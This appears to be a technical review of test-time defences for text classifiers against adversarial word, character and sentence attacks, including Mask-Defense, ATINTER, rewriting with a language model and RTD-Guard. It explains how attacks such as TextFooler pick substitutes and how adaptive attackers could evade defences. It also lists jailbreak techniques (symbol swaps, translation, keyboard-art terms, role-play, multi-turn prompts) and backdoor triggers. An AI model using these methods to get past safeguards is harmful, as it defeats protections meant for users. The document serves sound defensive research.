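# Defending language systems at test time against adversarial text of unknown type that arrives one input at a time

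## The attacks, and what the defender does not know

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered so that a language system gets it wrong while a human reader still understands it. The system is often a classifier, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed list: spam or legitimate mail, favourable or unfavourable review, real or fake news. It can also be a chatbot trained to refuse certain requests. By 2004, researchers had shown that small changes to junk mail could get it past the simple statistical classifiers in spam filters. Attacks on neural networks, the kind of model behind today's language systems, followed about a decade later, first with images and then with text.

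That history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nearest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It uses *evasion* for attacks on the inputs of a deployed model and *poisoning* for attacks that tamper with training. An evasion attack produces an *adversarial example*, a modified input that makes the deployed model misclassify or misbehave. When the input is text, it can more plainly be called a perturbed input. A clean input is any text that nobody has altered to fool the system, even if it contains typing errors. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on systems that take actions on their own, but it sorts attacks under the same headings (stage of the model's life,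 attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge). The 2025 definitions stand until NIST settles the draft's wording.

### What counts as a perturbed input

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the definition as a pair of conditions. Let $F$ be the target classifier, the deployed model that the attacker wants to fool and the defender wants to protect. Let $X$ be the original text and $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one. The alteration succeeds if

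$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score that still counts as the same meaning. In words, the label changes and the meaning roughly does not. An attacker has reason to start only from texts that the classifier gets right, so a changed label is normally a wrong one.

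A classifier correctly labels an invented restaurant review, "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", as negative. An attacker can change individual characters, change words or rephrase the whole sentence.

| Attack type | Altered review |
|---|---|
| Characters | The soup was cold and the waiter was rdue. |
| Words | The soup was chilly and the waiter was discourteous. |
| Sentence | Our waiter had no manners and brought us soup that had gone cold. |

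Any reader takes all three for complaints. If the classifier labels one of them positive, the attack has worked.

An attacker can change every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see, but in text every changed letter is visible, and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore need to measure how much an attack has altered the text. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual proxies: the share of words changed, the number of character edits, the number of new grammatical errors, and how improbable the sentence is under a language model. Jin and colleagues used a program to convert the original and altered sentences into vectors and measure the angle between them.

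These measures only estimate meaning, and may do so poorly. Jin and colleagues reported that human judges found their altered sentences similar to the originals and acceptable as English. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite view in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used masked language model (one trained to guess words hidden from sentences). Combining human ratings of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues likewise found most perturbed inputs unnatural enough for people and machines to pick out, and when they required attacks to produce more natural text, success rates dropped sharply. So a good share of the text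 in standard tests probably passes these measures without preserving meaning or reading naturally, and a defence may score well on those tests partly because the attacks are clumsy.

The formula has another limit, which matters more to a defender. The defender cannot use it to recognise a perturbed input, because $\mathrm{Sim}$ compares the altered text with the original, which the defender never receives.

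### How an attack finds its words

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion changes the classifier's score for the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards those that change the sentence's meaning too much, and keeps the one that most lowers the score for the correct label. It repeats this with the next word until the classifier's label changes.

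The search can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy with few queries. On short movie reviews, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six, or three to four words in a twenty-word review. It needed about 166 queries to the classifier per review. Longer texts took more queries, about 4,400 each for news articles averaging 885 words.

Other attacks that recur in tests of defences vary this recipe:

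- PWWS takes its synonyms from a dictionary, and orders the replacements by weighing each word's influence together with the damage its best synonym does.
- BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for each position, so that they fit the surrounding sentence.
- DeepWordBug leaves the vocabulary alone and misspells the influential words by swapping, inserting, deleting or replacing characters.

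*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them one at a time, but leaves the chosen word visible when BERT generates substitutes, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, the attack also has to filter out antonyms, which BERT does not separate from synonyms. On Yelp reviews, it changed 4.1% of the words, compared with 12.8% for TextFooler, and used 273 queries rather than 743. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 6.6% for TextFooler. A defence tuned to odd word choices has less evidence to use when the substitutes come from a model of ordinary usage.

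All four are *black-box* attacks. In NIST's terms, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's workings and can only send it queries, while a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. A *gray-box* attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Black-box attacks also differ in what they need each query to return. TextFooler is *score-based* because it needs the classifier's confidence in each label, while a *decision-based* attack needs only the label. Perturbed inputs that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker may also run the whole search against a substitute model and send the target only the finished text. The defender then never sees the hundreds of trial queries.

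### Why training on known attacks does not settle the matter

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means generating perturbed inputs, labelling them correctly and training the classifier on them. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up against evasion in general, though it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

Adversarial training is harder with text because it requires finding the worst possible alteration of each training example, and searching over discrete words is slow. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, describe a common shortcut: altering the numerical vectors that represent words instead of the words themselves. The altered vectors may not correspond to any real sentence, and the results in their benchmark are weak. On a set of movie-review sentences, the TextFooler attack reduced an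 undefended BERT classifier's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6%. A BERT classifier trained with one such shortcut, projected gradient descent, fell from 92.6% to 8.7%.

Better results are possible when the training text resembles the attack. Hauser and colleagues added such text to the training data and prevented many of the attacks they studied; with a further processing step after training, attack success rates fell below 5%. This is good evidence for training against an attack the defender has guessed correctly, but little evidence that the training will stop a different one. If the attacker switches from synonyms to misspellings, or even to a different source of synonyms, the defender has to collect new examples and retrain, and the classifier is exposed in the meantime. Wang and Lin therefore argue that defenders should not count on knowing how an attacker picks synonyms. The strongest methods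 in their benchmark were training methods that do not need this knowledge and work by keeping the classifier from becoming overconfident. A defender can use one of these methods and add further protection after training.

A test-time defence protects a model while it is in use rather than during training. Official advice has moved in a similar direction. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems.

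### Three restrictions, and what each one removes

Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier defences either target one type of attack or need some knowledge of the attack being used. A defender who does not know the attack type has no labelled examples of it, and so cannot build a detector the usual way, by training a second model to tell clean inputs from perturbed ones. The defender also has no examples for setting the detector's threshold. Repairs designed for one type of attack fail against others. A spelling corrector would turn "rdue" back into "rude", but it would not undo the replacement of "rude" with "discourteous", which is correctly spelt and fits the sentence.

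The defender can still hope that different attacks leave a common trace, and there is evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues trained a general anomaly detector to catch attacks of any type, and it identified perturbed inputs at the character, word and sentence levels. They also found that a single random change, such as inserting an adverb or machine-translating the text into another language and back, undid the attack in more than half of the perturbed inputs they tried. This is probably because a search like TextFooler's stops as soon as the label flips, so the resulting text is often just past the classifier's decision boundary, and a small change can move it back. An attacker who knows the defence can search for text further past the boundary.

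Real inputs arrive as a mix of clean and perturbed text, with no labels to tell the defender which is which. The defender also does not know the prevalence (the share of perturbed inputs), which may change from day to day. The defender cannot treat every input as hostile, because each clean input that a defence spoils is a new error. Unusual text is not proof of an attack either, since ordinary people make typing errors, use slang and write in their second language. Researchers commonly report accuracy on a wholly clean test set and then on a wholly perturbed one, but neither figure alone shows how accurate a system is on a mixed stream.

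The last restriction is that inputs arrive one at a time and each needs a prompt answer. The defender has no batch in which to look for words that have suddenly become common, or to compare each text with its neighbours. It can compare a text only with the training data and with whatever it has stored from earlier inputs. Querying the model repeatedly also delays the answer, since a defence that classifies twenty altered copies of each text and takes a vote does twenty times the work. The attacker has no such time limit and may find it worthwhile to make four thousand queries to attack one news article, but the defender has to respond to the result in about the time any other article would take.

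### What the defender can see, and what the defender can change

NIST applies the terms black-box and white-box to attackers, but the distinction also matters for defenders. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface receives only its outputs, perhaps a label and a confidence score. A company that runs its own model can also inspect its internal states, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. With gradients, a defender can estimate how much a decision depends on every word in one forward and one backward pass through the model. A defender who has only the outputs must remove words one at a time, as TextFooler does. This takes $n + 1$ queries for a text of $n$ words, which is 21 for a short review and 886 for an average article in the fake-news set.

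Defences also differ in what they alter. Mask-Defense, RAPID and DiffTextPure leave the model unchanged and rewrite the input to try to remove the perturbation. RTD-Guard and GPS detect suspect text and let the operator decide what to do with it. Work on reasoning models instead uses more computation on each input. Other defences change the model. CTTA-T updates a text classifier from the unlabelled inputs it receives, a practice known as test-time adaptation, while Test-Time Immunization and JailbreaksOverTime learn from attacks already detected. A bad update stays in the model and affects later answers, whereas a bad rewrite affects only one. Some of the inputs used for these updates may also come from the attacker.

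### Why jailbreaks belong with altered sentences

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. It looks unlike a restaurant review with two words changed, but it fits the same definition fairly well if "refuses" and "answers" are treated as two labels. The attacker takes a forbidden request that the chatbot refuses when it is put in plain words, and rewrites it without changing what it asks for, so that the label changes from "refuses" to "answers".

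Jailbreaks and attacks on classifiers also use similar techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks that replace letters with symbols, swap in synonyms ("pilfer" for "steal"), or translate the whole prompt into a less common language. These correspond closely to character, word and sentence attacks on classifiers. In another of their examples, a forbidden term drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters gets past a chatbot that censors the same term in plain English. They put the distance in meaning between the two prompts at zero. Some automated searches for jailbreaks are also adapted directly from methods for attacking classifiers.

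Defences have also been adapted from classifiers to chatbots. Paraphrasing a prompt before it reaches the chatbot is the same defence as rewriting a classifier's input. SmoothLLM, which combines a chatbot's responses to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, is based on a method for protecting classifiers.

Attacks on chatbots do not fit this setting perfectly. The attacker does not need to keep the text natural, since there may be no human reader to deceive. Some jailbreaks unfold over several turns of seemingly harmless conversation, so no single input is the attack. Others use role-play, giving the chatbot a character whose habits conflict with the chatbot's rules. If a defence can recover the plain version of a misspelt or encoded request, the chatbot will receive a request it already refuses. A role-play prompt may have no such plain version, so a defence that repairs the input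 is much less useful against it.

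## Mask-Defense: rewriting every sentence without knowing the attack

A defender who cannot tell clean inputs from perturbed ones can replace a few words in every text before classifying it. In *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023) built a simple version of this defence, which they called Mask-Defense, from an off-the-shelf BERT model and a table of word vectors. The "adaptation" in the title refers to changing the input sentence, while the classifier's parameters stay the same.

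Mask-Defense is an early version of the idea, but probably not the first. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces text purification to a method by Linyang Li, Demin Song and Xipeng Qiu that also hides words and has a masked language model refill them. Mask-Defense is easier to follow step by step, and its failures show fairly clearly what later systems had to improve.

### Choosing the words and replacing them

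The method relies on attacks leaving behind words that fit their surroundings badly. It needs no training and no examples of attacks. For each incoming text it works as follows:

1. Hide each word in turn and run BERT on the rest of the text. If $w_i$ is the word in position $i$, its loss is $\ell_i = -\log p(w_i \mid \text{all the other words})$, which is high when BERT gives the word a low probability. Save BERT's 50 likeliest words for that position.
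2. Rank the positions from the highest loss to the lowest.
3. Take the highest-ranked position and go through its 50 candidates, likeliest first. Accept the first candidate whose similarity to the present word is at least $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between all pairs of words in the vector table. If no candidate qualifies, or BERT predicts the word that is already there, leave the word alone.
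4. Move down the ranking until three words have changed or 50 positions have had their turn. Then send the text to the classifier.

The similarity test is needed because BERT predicts words from context alone. In "Today was a ... day", it may rate "good" and "bad" as equally likely, but swapping one for the other would change the meaning of a review. The vectors in the table place synonyms close together, so "bad" should fail as a replacement for "good". However, the threshold is loose. If similarities followed a bell curve, about one in 44 word pairs would pass, leaving hundreds of acceptable replacements for a single word in a large vocabulary.

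The ranking is also imprecise. A word can have a high loss because it is odd, or merely because many other words would have fit equally well. McDermott and colleagues give the example of "I saw a big ...", where almost any noun fits. A harmless surname in a news report will often have as high a loss as an attacker's clumsy synonym.

Step 3 has a more serious restriction. The algorithm skips any word that has no vector in the table, because it cannot compute that word's similarity to other words. Most misspellings have no vector, so in the restaurant review with the "rdue" waiter, Mask-Defense would probably skip the one word that needed repair. The defender does not have to identify the attack, but the method as written is designed to repair substituted words, and both attacks in the experiments, TextFooler and PWWS, substitute words.

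### A football report, attacked and repaired

One example is a news item headed "Kerr happy with Irish win", in which the Republic of Ireland manager welcomes a 3-0 victory over Cyprus. The classifier labelled it as sport. After TextFooler changed eight words, the classifier labelled it as world news. Mask-Defense then changed three words, which restored the sport label.

| Original | After TextFooler | After Mask-Defense |
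|---|---|---|
| Kerr (in the headline) | Keir | Keir |
| manager | governance | manager |
| Brian | Daren | Daren |
| win (in the report) | getting | victory |
| so | where | where |
| many | countless | countless |
| had | ha | were |
| pulled | kicked | kicked |

Only "manager" restores the original word. "Victory" is a good synonym for the lost "win", and these two words probably brought back the label. Five of the attacker's words remain. The third repair adds a new false claim to the report, that players who had pulled out of the squad "were kicked out" of it. The method aims to recover the label, $F(X_{\text{def}}) = F(X)$, where $X_{\text{def}}$ is the rewritten text, and it can do this without recovering what the writer wrote. An operator should therefore classify the rewritten text but use the received text for every other purpose.

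### How often the repair works

McDermott and colleagues attacked two BERT classifiers, one that sorts AG News items into four topics and one that sorts Yelp reviews into favourable and unfavourable. For each combination of data set and attack, they collected 1,000 successful attacks and ran Mask-Defense on them. They also ran it on 1,000 clean texts from each data set and counted how many kept their correct labels.

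| Data set | TextFooler attacks reversed | PWWS attacks reversed | Clean texts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 79.0% | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Yelp | 75.6% | 65.7% | 98.7% |

These are good results for a method with no training, but they are shares of *successful* attacks, not accuracies under attack. TextFooler had failed on 19.8% of the AG News texts without any defence. If Mask-Defense left the labels on those texts unchanged, the classifier's overall accuracy on attacked news would be about 79%, compared with 94% on clean news. The same calculation for PWWS on Yelp gives about 66%, compared with 97%.

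The clean figures mean 18 new errors per thousand correctly classified news items and 13 per thousand reviews. The comparison includes only texts that the classifier already had right, so it does not count existing errors that rewriting happened to correct. Every clean input is exposed to the risk of a new error, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how common attacks are.

McDermott and colleagues also report similarity scores above 0.93 between the texts before and after rewriting. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the rewrite of an attacked text is compared with the attacked version. Also, a long text with three words changed will remain similar to the earlier version whether or not the changes are good.

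### Why some attacks survive

Three replacements worked about as well on Yelp reviews, which averaged 179 words, as on news items, which averaged 53. This suggests that most attacked texts sit just past the decision boundary, so the defence doesn't have to undo most of the attacker's changes.

The failures support this reading. McDermott and colleagues recorded the classifier's loss on each attacked text before the repair. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. On AG News, the TextFooler attacks that Mask-Defense reversed had an average loss of 1.28, and those it failed to reverse had 2.24, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 28% and 11%. The attacks it failed to reverse had the higher average loss in all four settings, including Yelp with PWWS, where the averages were 2.56 and 3.58, or about 8% and 3%.

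PWWS texts had higher losses than TextFooler texts throughout, which may be why they were harder to repair even though PWWS is the older and simpler attack. McDermott and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that TextFooler's stricter constraints on grammar and meaning limit the damage it can do.

The defender also cannot tell when to stop making replacements. An attack stops when the label changes, but a defender cannot rely on that signal, because a change from "world" to "sport" could mean that the replacement undid an attack or that it spoiled a clean text. Mask-Defense therefore always makes three replacements, which is too few for a heavily altered text and more than a clean one needs. McDermott and colleagues propose estimating how perturbed a text is and adjusting the number accordingly, but this would require a form of detection, which the method otherwise avoids.

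All of these attacks targeted the undefended classifier. An adaptive attacker could run Mask-Defense privately and send only the texts that still fool the classifier afterwards. The loss figures indicate that the attacker would need to push a text past the decision boundary until the correct label has only a few per cent of the probability. The 79.0% figure therefore applies to an attacker who does not know that the defence exists.

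### What it costs to hide every word

A text of $n$ words needs $n$ passes through BERT, one for each hidden word, and then one pass through the classifier. The replacement step uses the saved predictions and adds no passes. An average AG News item takes about 54 passes instead of one, and an average Yelp review about 180. BERT splits uncommon words into fragments, so these numbers are slightly higher if the program hides fragments rather than whole words.

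Each pass also has to process the whole text, so the total work grows at least with the square of its length. A Yelp review is 3.4 times as long as a news item and needs more than 11 times the computation. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the work. McDermott and colleagues point out that comparable defences for images need repeated rounds of optimisation on each input, while Mask-Defense needs only forward passes. Still, fifty forward passes is a lot for a busy spam filter.

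### Training a rewriter on attacks

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do all the rewriting. Their ATINTER system places a T5 model, which turns one text into another, in front of an unchanged classifier. They ran TextFooler on an entire training set and trained T5 to turn each attacked text back into its original. TextFooler changes one word at a time, so they also included the partly altered texts. They added clean texts paired with themselves so that T5 would learn to leave clean texts unchanged.

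ATINTER therefore needs training, and its training data includes examples of one attack. The clean-text pairs seem to have preserved accuracy on clean inputs, which fell by no more than half a point on any of four data sets. Under TextFooler, ATINTER raised accuracy from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News, but only from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences.

The results don't show that ATINTER is worse than Mask-Defense, because Mask-Defense had a much easier test. Gupta and colleagues let the attack query ATINTER's rewriter and the classifier together without limit, so it could try another substitution whenever the rewriter undid one. Mask-Defense was tested on finished texts that an attack had prepared against a different target.

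Most of ATINTER's benefit came from training on examples of the attack. Gupta and colleagues trained another version without examples from a real attack, using Wikipedia sentences in which they had randomly swapped 15% of the words for near neighbours. It reached 9.6% on SST-2 under TextFooler. Training on TextFooler examples gave 24.0%, and training on both gave 26.5%.

Some of the improvement in accuracy carried over to attacks the rewriter had not seen. Accuracy on SST-2 under the misspelling attack DeepWordBug rose from 18.6% to 25.3%, although the training examples contained only word substitutions. Against BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT, the gain was negligible (33.9% to 34.2%). Gupta and colleagues suspect that BAE's source of words is too different from TextFooler's. The rewriter also transferred unevenly between subjects. A rewriter trained on movie reviews raised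 accuracy on AG News under TextFooler to 30.8%, less than half of what one trained on news achieved.

Enlarging the T5 rewriter from 60 million to 3 billion parameters raised average accuracy across five attacks on SST-2 from 21.9% to 45.9%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. However, the standard version, with 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier and adds no rewriter.

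### Rewriting the whole sentence with a general language model

By 2025 a defender could ask a general-purpose model for a rewrite without training anything. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, had GPT-4o produce three versions of each text: a paraphrase in neutral language, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. The classifier labels all three and the majority wins, with the summary deciding ties. Rewriting everything avoids the problem of finding the altered words, at the cost of three generated texts and three classifications per input. (A reasoning model can do the same job with more computation still.)

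The system needs no training, but its design drew on known attacks. Jiang and colleagues wrote five candidate prompts for each kind of rewriting and picked the best by trying them on clean and attacked text. This depends on known attacks much less than training on thousands of examples does, but a defender could not test prompts against an attack that is still unknown.

On AG News, with RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) as the classifier, the vote raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.3% to 86.3%, and under DeepWordBug from 32.9% to 87.4%. Accuracy on clean news fell from 94.6% to 92.4%. On clean SST-2 reviews, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.1%, which Jiang and colleagues present as an improvement. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 277 texts, which would make the difference a single review.

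The Mask-Defense paper tested ATINTER in the same way as its own method, preparing the attacks first and rewriting the finished texts afterwards. It reports much lower figures for ATINTER on SST-2, such as 24.2% under TextFooler compared with 79.1% for Mask-Defense. But all four ATINTER figures are within about two points of those that Gupta and colleagues obtained with an attack that could query the defended system. Finished texts should have been easier for ATINTER than such an attack, so the two methods may not have faced the same test. GPT-4o is very likely the better rewriter, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

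Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. Backdoors are not test-time attacks, but two of the triggers were the style and the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, which word-by-word repair could hardly remove. On SST-2, rewriting reduced the success rate of a poetic-style trigger from 78.7% to 23.5%, and that of a grammatical trigger from 87.4% to 43.7%. This suggests that full rewriting counters some sentence-level alterations, though not reliably.

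Sending every input to an outside company may be too slow, too expensive or a breach of confidentiality. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 ordinary sentences. These local rewriters need training but no attack examples. They kept most of the protection, reaching 82.0% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, but did more harm to clean text. Accuracy on clean news fell to 88.8%, nearly six points below the undefended classifier. That loss is roughly three times the one Mask-Defense caused on clean news, though in a rather different experiment.

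### Leaving the blanks empty

Mask-Defense hides words to find better replacements. If the attacker inserted the hidden word, leaving it blank may work better than replacing it. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2025, in the 2026 volume of *Computational Linguistics*), Yang, Yang and colleagues replaced suspicious words with BERT's [MASK] token, which marks a blank.

A classifier trained without blanks may handle them badly, so Yang and colleagues added blanks to the beginning of every training text, equal in number to 20% of its length. The training data contained no attacks. When a new text arrives, the system looks up how often each of its word fragments occurred in the training data, replaces the rarest 20% with blanks, and classifies the result. This requires a table of counts and one pass through the classifier.

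They also tested the alternatives, and those results are the most useful in the paper for judging Mask-Defense. The figures below are accuracies under TextFooler when the system removes the rarest fifth of a text's words and then either leaves the gaps or has a masked language model refill them.

| Data set | Ordinary classifier, blanks left | Ordinary classifier, words refilled | Trained with blanks, blanks left | Trained with blanks, words refilled |
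|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 41.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% | 52.9% |
| AG News | 46.2% | 57.5% | 82.3% | 71.0% |
| IMDb (long movie reviews) | 43.7% | 45.2% | 76.3% | 69.8% |
| MR (short movie reviews) | 37.8% | 47.3% | 55.2% | 53.2% |

Refilling was better on three of the four data sets with an ordinary classifier, but leaving the blanks empty was better on all four with a classifier trained on blanks. So Mask-Defense's decision to refill is reasonable for a defender who cannot retrain the classifier, but a defender who can should probably skip the refilling. The second column is also the closest thing here to an outside check on Mask-Defense, because it uses the same principle but a different rule for choosing words and no synonym test. Refilling clearly helped, raising accuracy on AG News from 19.1% to 57.5%.

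Blanking out a fifth of every text hardly changed clean accuracy, which stayed at 92.8% on AG News and rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the other three sets. These classifiers evidently don't depend most on the rarest words. That might not hold for a task that depends on rare words, such as sorting medical notes by drug name. Blanking out 20% worked best in most cases, though some longer texts benefited from 25% or 30%. Performance declined beyond that.

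Under TextFooler, filtering by rarity removed 91.8% of the altered fragments on AG News but 69.1% on SST-2, along with 4.7% and 8.9% of the unaltered ones. A detector based on a masked language model caught 98.5% on AG News, and accuracy there rose from 82.3% to 88.7%. The count table is faster. Looking up rare words and classifying the result took 38% to 91% longer than classification alone, whereas Mask-Defense multiplies the number of passes by the length of the text.

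The headline comparisons warrant caution because Yang and colleagues copied most of the competing results from earlier papers, whose tests differed. They also compared their word detectors on what appear to be identical sets of attacked texts, so the attacks were not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the frequency table could restrict the search to common words.

### Correcting the representation instead of the words

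A classifier such as BERT turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, called a vector, before it assigns a label. A defender with access to these internal vectors can try to clean them instead of changing the text. DiffuseDef adds random noise to the vectors and then removes it over several steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes it as the clearest use of a true diffusion model in text defence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler operation, called PuRe, in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*.

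Let $X$ be a table with one row for each fragment's vector. PuRe finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the largest part of the table and subtracts everything that lies along it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Here $Xv_1$ measures how far each fragment extends in that direction, and the subtraction reduces this distance to zero. A fixed weighting step then combines the rows into one vector for the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues expected removing the dominant direction to help because common words tend to line up along it, which gives an attacker a predictable direction to exploit. Spreading the vectors more evenly should leave fewer weak spots. Their experiments only partly support this hypothesis.

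PuRe has to be in place while the classifier learns its task, but this training needs no attack examples. The attacks in its evaluation queried the defended classifier. Under TextFooler, PuRe raised accuracy from 25.3% to 67.9% on a set of subjective and objective sentences, and from 2.3% to 17.2% on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition dataset. Accuracy on clean text usually fell by one to three points. Classification took 1.1 times as long, the smallest delay of any defence in this section that acts on each input.

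The component tests complicate the explanation. On SST-2, subtracting the dominant direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.3% to 10.3%. The weighting step alone gave 16.1%, and the two together gave 30.4%. The method of finding $v_1$ mattered as well. Wang and colleagues used a fast approximation that involves random numbers, and when they substituted the exact calculation, accuracy dropped to 24.5% on SST-2 and to 3.9% on MRPC. Randomness makes the classifier's scores fluctuate, which can mislead an attack that compares scores to choose its next word. Some of PuRe's advantage may therefore come from confusing the search and not from a better representation. (DiffTextPure uses randomness on purpose, with repeated random rewriting and a vote.)

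PuRe was also weaker on Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test any model with more than one billion parameters.

### Putting the results side by side

Four of these defences have results for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. A fifth row, included for comparison, comes from Wang and Lin's benchmark, whose best method, TTSO++, acts only during training. It divides the classifier's scores by a large number, adjusted for each example's uncertainty, to prevent overconfidence. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy without and with the defence.

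| Defence | Needs training | Used attack examples | Attack could query the defended system | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATINTER | Rewriter | Yes | Yes | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% |
| GPT-4o rewriting | No | To choose prompts | No | 91.7% → 92.1% | 4.7% → 79.1% |
| Defensive Dual Masking | Classifier | No | Apparently not | 91.6% → 91.9% | 4.6% → 63.3% |
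| PuRe | Classifier | No | Yes | 92.1% → 90.9% | 6.3% → 30.4% |
| TTSO++ | Classifier | No | Yes | 91.5% → 91.8% | 6.6% → 43.3% |

The two highest scores come from the two tests in which the attack apparently could not adapt to the defence. The ranking in the last column is therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence, although GPT-4o rewriting and Defensive Dual Masking would not necessarily fall to 30% against an attack that could adapt.

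The comparison between PuRe and TTSO++ is much safer. The two papers' results for undefended BERT on MRPC match to two decimal places, and both papers used the same attack software on entire test sets. Under TextFooler, TTSO++ reached 42.5% on MRPC, compared with 17.2% for PuRe, and 38.1% on MR, compared with 25.9%. It lengthened training by about a tenth and requires no extra step at test time. Wang and Lin have an interest in the result because TTSO++ is their own method, but they also co-wrote PuRe and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

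Their benchmark includes no rewriting defence, so it does not show whether rewriting beats training. It does make PuRe hard to recommend to anyone who can retrain a BERT classifier. A company that rents its classifier through an online interface cannot retrain it, and cannot use Defensive Dual Masking either. It can still put Mask-Defense, ATINTER or a general language model in front of the classifier, because all three change only the input text.

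## RTD-Guard: detecting altered words with two queries

Mask-Defense rewrites every input because it cannot identify the altered ones. A detector only flags suspicious inputs, so a clean input that isn't flagged reaches the classifier unchanged. But some detectors are slow because, as in Mask-Defense, they run a model once for every word. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a detector that queries the classifier twice, however long the text is.

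### A training task that resembles an attack

RTD stands for replaced-token detection, a task that Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, introduced as a cheaper way to train language models. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit that these models read.) Two networks train side by side. The generator, a small masked language model, receives text with about 15% of the tokens hidden and fills each gap with a plausible guess. The discriminator then reads the filled-in text and estimates, for every token, the probability $D(x,t)$ that the token at position $t$ is the original one. Its training loss is

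$$-\sum_{t\,\text{original}} \log D(x,t) \;-\; \sum_{t\,\text{replaced}} \log\bigl(1 - D(x,t)\bigr)$$

which is low when the discriminator gives original tokens a high probability and replaced tokens a low one. If the generator happens to guess the hidden word correctly, the token counts as original. BERT learns only from the hidden 15% of each text, while the discriminator learns from every token, which is where the saving comes from.

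Clark and colleagues discarded the generator after training and adapted the discriminator to other tasks, such as answering questions. Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator for its original task, without further training. Like the generator, an attack such as TextFooler replaces some words of a text with plausible alternatives and leaves the rest alone. The BAE attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, does almost exactly what the generator does.

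The replacements the discriminator sees in training differ from an attacker's. The generator replaces words at random positions, mostly with likely ones, whereas an attacker targets influential words and picks the most damaging substitutes. This should make an attacker's words easier to spot, because the most damaging substitute is often not the most natural. But the generator is trained only to predict text, not to fool the discriminator, so the discriminator never trains on words chosen to evade it. Clark and colleagues tried training the generator to fool the discriminator, but kept the simpler method because it gave better results on language tasks.

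### From suspicious words to a flag

RTD-Guard handles each text in four steps:

1. Run the discriminator once to get a probability $p_i$ for each token that it is a replacement.
2. Make a copy of the text, $x^m$, in which blanks replace the five tokens with the highest $p_i$.
3. Send the original text $x$ and the copy to the classifier. If $c$ is the label the classifier gives the original, and $f(x)_c$ its confidence in that label, compute $S = \bigl(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\bigr)^2$.
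4. Flag the text if $S$ exceeds 0.09.

Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that a review is favourable. If its confidence falls to 55% on the copy, the score is $0.40^2 = 0.16$ and RTD-Guard flags the review. If it falls only to 85%, the score is 0.01 and the review passes. The threshold corresponds to a change of 0.3 in either direction. Zhu and colleagues square the change to amplify large shifts, but applying a threshold of 0.3 to the size of the change would flag the same texts.

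RTD-Guard flags a text only if the words that look out of place also strongly affect the classifier's prediction. A strange surname in a clean news report may get the highest $p_i$, but blanking it seldom changes the predicted topic. The word "terrible" may decide the label of a clean review, but it fits its sentence and so is probably not blanked. An attacker's substitute must affect the prediction in order to change the label, and it is usually a little out of place as well.

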